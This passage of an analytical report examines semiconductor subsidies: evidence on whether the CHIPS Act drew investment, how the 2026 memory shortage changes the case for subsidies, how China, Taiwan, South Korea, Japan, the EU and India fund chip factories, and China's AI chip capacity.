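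The economists compared job growth in 149 counties that already had chip facilities with growth in counties that had other high-tech industries. They then compared 83 counties that had fabs with counties whose chip facilities did no fabrication. Anything that affected all high-tech counties equally, such as a national recovery, would drop out of these comparisons. In both, the gap began to widen around the Senate vote in June 2021, more than a year before the CHIPS Act became law. They estimated a gain of 110 chip jobs per county in the first comparison and 180 in the second, or about 15,000 to 16,000 jobs nationally. The Semiconductor Industry Association had forecast 42,000.

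This is better evidence than a list of announcements because it includes a comparison group. But the pandemic had caused a severe chip shortage by 2021, which gave fabs a reason to hire regardless of what Congress did and would have affected the same counties at the same time. The study also measures jobs, which a company can add at an existing plant without deciding to build a new one.

Cato answers that companies expecting the credit should have waited to build, because it excluded money spent before the law passed, but construction sped up instead. Lincicome adds that the Act's passage was uncertain until the end, and concludes that many, if not most, of the early announcements probably had nothing to do with the Act.

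The incentive to wait was weaker than Cato suggests, because the credit covered later spending on fabs already under construction. Suppose that before August 2022 a company had spent $3 billion on the $23 billion home fab in the earlier example. It would lose $750 million in credits on that money but still receive $5 billion on the rest. Waiting a year would have cost it at least $2.2 billion in delayed sales. A company could therefore sensibly start early whether it fully expected the credit or didn't expect it at all, so the construction boom is consistent with either expectation.

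Some companies waited for subsidies. GlobalFoundries announced a second fab in Malta, New York, in July 2021, and local media reported six months later that the company would not submit construction plans until the CHIPS Act passed. TSMC's second Arizona fab and Samsung's Texas plant also fell behind schedule while the companies waited for grants. These cases suggest that the money affected at least the timing. They don't prove that the fabs depended on it, because a company that expects a subsidy has reason to hold back, and to complain about delays, whether or not it needs the help.

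The subsidies probably moved some leading-edge fabs to the United States and led companies to build others sooner, especially TSMC's second and third, while also paying for much that companies had already decided to build. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much investment falls into each group. The record doesn't fully support either Scissors, who is generally critical of industrial policy but calls the CHIPS Act "unambiguously successful" in raising private investment, or Cato, which thinks most of the tax credit is a windfall.

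### Whether the 2026 memory shortage makes subsidies unnecessary

Memory makers need public money less than usual. DRAM prices have risen sharply, and Samsung forecast that its operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Wei told analysts in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with about 68% at his own company. Cato argues that companies facing such a shortage will add capacity without subsidies.

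Companies will probably build more fabs during a shortage, but not necessarily in the United States. Suppose a shortage doubled the yearly revenue of both fabs in the worked example from $8 billion to $16 billion for their whole lives. The foreign fab would be worth about $67 billion and the home fab about $61 billion. Both would be hugely profitable, but the company would still gain $6.4 billion by building abroad. A shortage could also widen the gap, because American fabs take longer to build. Losing the first year's sales would cost the home fab about $11.6 billion at the higher prices, compared with $4.2 billion at normal ones.

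Micron's behaviour fits this reasoning. The expansion it described in June 2026 was in Taiwan and Singapore, and its first New York fab was still four years away.

Cato's argument is stronger for a company that is building everywhere it can, because an American fab adds to its Asian ones instead of replacing them. TSMC is close to doing this. Wei said in July that the company was moving as fast as possible in Taiwan and Japan as well as Arizona, and in October that demand was still far above what it could supply, according to Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*. A subsidy for TSMC's fifth fab is therefore more likely to be a windfall than the subsidy for its second, which the company planned before the worst of the shortage.

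Today's high memory prices are also a poor guide to prices when a new fab opens. Analysts expect the main new memory plants to start production from 2028, and prices could then fall sharply. Micron's New York fab is due in 2030. If prices have fallen by then, Micron may postpone the fab again, since it has up to ten years from the start of construction before the tax credit's rules become stricter.

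## How China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Europe and India pay for chip factories

American subsidies compete with money that other governments offer, often to the same few companies. China mostly buys shares in its own chipmakers. Taiwan and South Korea cut chipmakers' taxes, Japan and several European countries give grants, and India pays half the cost of a factory.

| Government | Main tool | Size | Main condition | One result |
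|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | State investment funds | 686.7 billion yuan (about $100 billion) in three national rounds | The state becomes a shareholder | CXMT had 10% of the DRAM market in spring 2026 |
| Taiwan | Tax credits | 25% of research spending and 5% of spending on advanced equipment | Minimum research spending and tax rate | TSMC is building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants at home |
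| South Korea | Tax credits and loans | 20% of large chipmakers' investment, 17 trillion won in loans | The credit only reduces tax owed | The Yongin cluster is under construction |
| Japan | Grants and shareholdings | About ¥1.2 trillion for TSMC's fabs, ¥2.9 trillion planned for Rapidus | Ten years of production at TSMC's fabs, a government veto at Rapidus | TSMC's first Japanese fab opened in late 2024 |
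| European Union | National grants that Brussels must approve | €5 billion for a TSMC joint venture in Dresden | The plant must be the first of its kind in Europe | Dresden is under construction, but Intel cancelled a larger project |
| India | Half of project costs | ₹760 billion | The company pays its share at the same time | Micron opened a packaging plant in early 2026 |

### China's state shareholders

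China's main tool is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It buys shares in companies such as SMIC, the country's largest foundry, and the memory maker Yangtze Memory. The finance ministry, state-owned companies and state banks supplied 138.7 billion yuan for the first round in 2014, 204 billion for the second in 2019 and 344 billion for the third in 2024, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China backs chipmakers as 'one team,' while Korean firms go it alone*. The United States will probably spend about as much on CHIPS Act grants and the Section 48D credit as China put into all three rounds, and TSMC invests that much in about 19 months at its 2026 rate.

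The Big Fund is only part of what the Chinese state contributes. State banks lend to chipmakers, and local governments provide land, power, water and often capital. State-owned investors from the city of Hefei financed about 80% of the first project at CXMT, now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. Between 2023 and 2025, CXMT lost 21 billion yuan while spending 185 billion, about twice its revenue, on research, buildings and machines. Few private shareholders would have accepted losses and spending on that scale. In 2026 the company raised $8.6 billion by listing its shares in Shanghai.

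City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash* argues that China's advantage now lies less in how much it spends than in how it invests. A government that owns shares can sell them when a company succeeds and invest the money in another. CXMT supports this argument, but it is an example chosen after it had succeeded, and it listed during a severe memory shortage. Other state-backed companies failed. Wuhan Hongxin, a foundry backed by local government, collapsed without making a chip, and the conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup went into bankruptcy in 2021. A year later, Chinese investigators detained several Big Fund managers on suspicion of corruption.

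More state-linked investors are adopting the model anyway. China Life, a state-owned insurer, plans a chip fund worth about $737 million, according to *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026). City News Service reports that the fund will run for eight years, long enough for a fab to open and start earning. Shenzhen and Wuhan announced industrial funds with similar structures in July 2026.

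China also exempts chipmakers from its 25% corporate income tax. Under a 2020 policy, companies that make 28-nanometre or more advanced chips pay none for ten years, starting with their first profitable year. Companies with older processes get shorter exemptions. These tiers reward better technology without an official having to judge each project, but the exemption doesn't help a company while it is losing money. CXMT, for example, survived its losses on shareholders' capital.

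Economists disagree about whether China's support for its chipmakers is unusually generous. Goldberg and colleagues found that it was not unusually large for the size of China's market, but their policy data end in 2022, before the Big Fund's largest round. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has since published a database that follows 525 large manufacturers up to 2024. Using that database, Hsiao (2026) reports the opposite conclusion in *OECD data show China-based semiconductor makers receive outsized industrial support*. Both could be right, since a country can spend a normal amount for its market and still give each of its companies far more than their rivals get.

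### What China's money has produced in AI chips

American export controls help Chinese chipmakers find customers but stop them from buying the best chipmaking machines. The controls keep most of Nvidia's processors out of China, which protects Huawei, the designer of the country's leading AI chips, much as a very high tariff would. China's own limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 add to the protection. Chinese regulators have also told new data centres that receive state money to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

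The bank UBS expects Chinese suppliers to provide nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. That share is a poor measure of progress, because it would also rise if imports collapsed and Chinese output stayed flat.

China's output of AI chips is still very small when measured by computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's because it makes about a quarter as many chips and its chips are much less powerful.

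High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit. Epoch AI worked out how many chips Huawei could make from each source of memory:

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC |
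| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

On these estimates, only 16% of Huawei's chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and about a third need foreign memory. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the US tightened its export controls in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then relied on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

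More state money would pay for more production lines, but it cannot quickly make them work well. Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of the HBM3 memory CXMT makes is usable. South Korean companies began shipping that generation in 2022. Heffernan cites an estimate that 26% of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90% at TSMC. If those figures describe similar chips, SMIC has to process about three and a half times as many wafers to get the same number of working chips (90 ÷ 26). SMIC's process also fits only half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) similarly found, looking at China's AI policy as a whole, that it is hard for even massive state support to overcome the controls on chips and equipment.

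Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of how much hardware this adds up to in one place. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate each building's power capacity from its rooftop cooling equipment, then inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. By November 2026 the site probably had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equal to 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000.

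Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has cost $6.4 billion so far and will reach a capacity of 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. China has plenty of electricity, so power supply is not what limits the site's capacity.

The Horinger data centre is weaker evidence of China's ability to make chips than it appears. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. If most of the chips at Horinger have the same parts, most of the silicon in China's showcase data centre was made in Taiwan and South Korea.

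The newer Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, so its performance is better evidence of what Chinese factories can do. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the chip. The system already handles substantial traffic from paying customers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, half of all requests got their first token (a word or part of a word) within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. Most of the text in the requests was already in the system's cache, which reduced the processing needed.

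According to DeepSeek figures reported in Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*, each Huawei Ascend chip earned about 37% as much revenue per hour as an unnamed competitor's chip at the same customer prices. DeepSeek did not publish its costs. If the competitor was Nvidia's B300, which Epoch AI prices at about $40,000 against an assumed $20,000 for the Ascend, Huawei's chip earns roughly a quarter less per dollar of its price (0.37 ÷ 0.5 = 0.74), which a Chinese company that can't buy the B300 would readily accept.

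Running a finished model is also easier than training one. DeepSeek earlier tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, according to an optimistic calculation by Epoch AI in which Chinese memory production for AI chips grows eighteenfold. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026. This would reassure anyone relying on export controls to keep China behind the frontier, but not anyone relying on them to keep China below a fixed level of compute.

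China's plan for 2026 to 2030 targets the parts of the supply chain that foreign governments can cut off. *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, describes "full-chain breakthroughs" in chips as the first of 17 tasks, covering design software, materials and equipment as well as factories. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

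### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's government took most of the early risk in its chip industry. Goldberg and colleagues describe how it set up a public pilot plant in the 1970s with technology from RCA, an American electronics company, then moved the results into new companies, including TSMC and UMC. When TSMC started in 1987, the government put up nearly half of its capital and the Dutch company Philips more than a quarter. As the industry matured, the government reduced its role and mostly offered tax breaks, cheap loans and land.

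Taiwan's main tax break today runs from 2023 to 2029. Any company that meets the thresholds can claim it, but they are so high that it suits few besides TSMC. A company must spend at least NT$6 billion a year and at least 6% of its revenue on research, and pay an effective tax rate of at least 15%. The credits can cut its tax bill by no more than half. Taiwan's 5% credit for equipment is much smaller than America's 35%, but TSMC already has its engineers, suppliers and cheapest fabs in Taiwan.

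South Korea raised its tax credit for large chipmakers' investment from 15% to 20% in 2025. Korea JoongAng Daily complains that Korean companies must still "fend for themselves" because they will pay for most of a 622 trillion won chip cluster planned south of Seoul by 2047. The government is offering 17 trillion won in low-interest loans and a 1.1 trillion won fund.

The complaint leaves out what the tax credit could be worth. If all 622 trillion won qualified and the 20% rate lasted, the credits would total about 124 trillion won, close to the 130 trillion won that the newspaper gives for China's Big Fund. The real figure will be lower, because some of the spending won't qualify and the credit may change long before 2047. But the newspaper is right that the credit does not share the companies' risk, since it helps least when memory prices crash and the companies owe little tax.

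Electricity and water are more urgent problems than money. The cluster will need more than 10 gigawatts of extra electricity and 1.1 million tonnes of water a day, and residents are opposing the power lines.

### Japan

Japan's grants cover a larger share of a project's cost than American grants do. The government can cover up to half of the investment in an advanced fab, and it promised TSMC up to ¥476 billion for its first plant in Kumamoto and ¥732 billion for its second. In return, TSMC must keep producing for at least ten years and raise output when chips are scarce. Japanese law sets these conditions, which helps explain how TSMC could get the money without a long American-style contract. The first plant makes mature chips, mainly for cars and cameras, so it does little for AI.

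Rapidus is a much riskier investment. Eight large Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido, though no Japanese company had made logic chips anywhere near that advanced. The founders put in ¥7.3 billion, and the government plans to provide about 400 times as much, ¥2.9 trillion, by the 2027 financial year through research contracts, share purchases and other support. The government also holds a special share that lets it veto important decisions.

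In July 2025 Rapidus produced its first working 2-nanometre transistors, on schedule. Volume production is due in 2027. The prototype shows that the company can use the process it licensed from IBM, but customers will care more about how many working chips each wafer yields, and Rapidus has yet to demonstrate good yields at scale.

### Europe

The European Chips Act of 2023 was meant to mobilise €43 billion of public and private money and double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. National governments, rather than the EU itself, provide most of the public money for factories, and the European Commission must approve their subsidies.

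EU law generally forbids state aid that distorts competition between member countries. The EU's Chips Act makes approval easier for a factory that would be the first of its kind in Europe, but the company must accept priority orders during a supply crisis. Germany offered to pay half of the €10 billion cost of the Dresden fab that TSMC is building with Bosch, Infineon and NXP. The EU approved the aid in August 2024, a year after the companies announced the project. The plant will make 28- to 12-nanometre chips, mostly for cars and industry.

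Germany promised Intel €9.9 billion for the largest project, two leading-edge fabs in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled it in July 2025 as its losses grew. Three months earlier, the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, had forecast that Europe's share would reach only 11.7% by 2030. The auditors also said the Commission controlled just 5% of the Act's expected funding, so it could not direct the rest towards a common plan.

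In September 2025 all 27 EU member states called for a revised law with faster approvals, and the European Commission put a successor, usually called Chips Act 2.0, on its programme for 2026. Faster approvals would help slightly, but they would not have saved Intel's planned factory in Magdeburg, for which the company had been promised subsidies but had too few customers.

### India

India started with many chip designers but no commercial chip fab. Its central government pays half the cost of an approved fab or packaging plant, and state governments often add another 20% or more. The central government pays its share as the company spends its own, so a company that stops building stops receiving money.

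Tata, an Indian conglomerate, is building the first large fab in Gujarat for about ₹910 billion. The Taiwanese foundry PSMC supplies the technology, which is for 28-nanometre and older chips. Micron's packaging plant in the same state cost $2.75 billion, of which the central and state governments agreed to pay 70%. Neither plant will make AI processors, and India is still several steps from making the most advanced chips.

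### Why governments use different tools

A tax credit works best where chipmakers pay a lot of tax. Taiwan can support TSMC by taxing it less, without asking the legislature for new money each year. Japan's Rapidus has no profits, so the same credit would give it nothing. The United States addresses this problem with direct pay, which lets a company receive the credit as cash even if it owes no tax. But that turns a tax cut into public spending, which many finance ministries would resist.

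Because the Chinese state controls the country's largest banks and many of its largest companies, it can raise money for chipmakers outside the ordinary budget, an option most governments lack. The money looks like an investment until a company fails, and then a bank or city investment fund may carry the loss on its books for years. City News Service presents this patience as a strength, but it also makes it easy for officials to keep paying for bad projects.

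Budget rules also affect how South Korea and Germany subsidize chip factories. Loans use up less of a budget than grants, which partly explains South Korea's preference for lending. Germany planned to pay for its chip subsidies from a special climate fund until its constitutional court removed €60 billion from the fund in November 2023. Ministers then had to find other money for the subsidies while they were still waiting for Intel to build.

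The EU can't easily offer an American-style tax credit, because it doesn't collect corporate income tax. Leaving subsidies to member states favours the richest ones. Germany could offer billions for a single plant, which a smaller country with cheaper land and labour could not match.

### Subsidies without a leading company or foreign technology

Governments in East Asia made capital cheap, but they also obtained foreign technology and spread it among local companies, as Goldberg and colleagues describe. From the 1950s, Japan's trade ministry decided which companies could license foreign chip technology, and in 40% of cases it forced changes that favoured the Japanese side. South Korea began its push in the late 1970s, when its income per person was about the same as Guatemala's. Its three big chip companies formed 22 technology alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985.

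China tried the same approach from the 1980s with much less success. Goldberg and colleagues favour an explanation by the political scientist John Minnich, who argues that China's domestic market for chips was too small to persuade foreign companies to share technology in exchange for access. By the time the market was large enough, in the 2010s, the United States was starting to restrict what its companies could share. Even CXMT, the best example of Chinese state investment succeeding, began with patents and documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker.

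In India, subsidies were not enough without a partner that knew how to make chips. In 2022 the mining group Vedanta and Foxconn announced a $19.5 billion chip venture, but neither had made chips on wafers before and they struggled to sign a partner that had. Foxconn pulled out in July 2023. Tata's project was offered much the same subsidy, and it went ahead because the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC agreed to teach Tata how to make chips.

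Rapidus has the foreign technology but not the leading company. Studies of other chipmakers suggest that costs fall by a fifth with each doubling of output. If that holds for Rapidus, its chips will initially cost much more to make than those of TSMC, which is many doublings ahead, and it will need customers willing to pay more while it learns. The early American industry had such a customer in the US military, which bought 72% of all integrated circuits in 1965. Japan's government can pay for the fab, but it doesn't buy enough 2-nanometre chips to use its full capacity.

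These cases suggest that a determined government can use public money to build an industry in memory or mature chips, given enough time and a source of technology. No government has yet used it to bring a logic chip company that started far behind to the leading edge after the technology's owners had stopped sharing it. China has made the largest attempt so far and is still some way from succeeding.

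### How companies play governments against each other

In 2022 Germany offered Intel €6.8 billion towards a €17 billion project. Intel said costs had risen and asked for more, and in June 2023 the two sides settled on €9.9 billion for a €30 billion project. The United States was negotiating its own grants with Intel at the time. Germany lost little because Intel cancelled the project before receiving the aid, but for two years the promise tied up money that other companies could have used.

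A rival bid raises the subsidy a country needs to offer to win a fab. Suppose a fab costs a company $6.4 billion more in country A than in country B, as in the earlier example, and A values the fab at $12 billion. If B offers nothing, A can win the fab for a little over $6.4 billion. If B will pay up to $4 billion, A has to offer $10.4 billion. The fab is built in A either way, and the extra $4 billion goes to the company's shareholders.

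If B is willing to pay $6 billion, A would have to offer $12.4 billion to match it, so A drops out. B gets the fab but has to beat A's best offer of $12 billion, which is worth $5.6 billion to the company after $6.4 billion in higher costs. Without A's bid, B would have got the fab without paying anything.

Governments bargain badly partly because they know little about each other's offers. A company can tell each government that another has offered more, and confidentiality rules make the claim hard to check. There are also so few leading-edge chipmakers that a government can't easily walk away from a deal with one.

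### Attempts to coordinate

In December 2022, the United States and the EU agreed through their Trade and Technology Council to tell each other about their chip subsidies and to share early warnings of shortages. The agreement set no limit on subsidies, and Germany raised its offer to Intel six months later. The Trump administration has since preferred bilateral deals that require partners to invest in the United States, which puts the United States in competition with those partners for fabs.

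The United States also proposed a "Chip 4" group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea was wary of offending China, where Samsung and SK hynix have large plants, and the group produced little beyond talks between officials. In December 2025 the State Department launched a broader partnership, Pax Silica, to secure the supply chain for AI. Its first members included Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The members promised to coordinate on investment and export controls but did not agree to any limit on their subsidies.

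World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit some subsidies, especially those that require the recipient to export or to use domestic parts. Most chip subsidies avoid both conditions. A country can still complain that another's subsidy harms its industry, but cases take years, and the WTO has had no working appeals body since 2019.

The EU's state aid rules are the strongest restraint in force on subsidy competition, because the Commission can forbid a subsidy or order a company to repay it. Before approving aid for a fab, the Commission checks whether the company needs the money, and it limits the grant to the project's funding gap. This stops France and Germany from bidding without limit for the same plant. But the Commission has no power over offers from the United States or Japan, and in 2023 it began letting member states match foreign subsidies for some green technologies. A similar rule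 for chips would help Europe win more fabs, but it would also give chipmakers another reason to get an American offer before negotiating with a European government.
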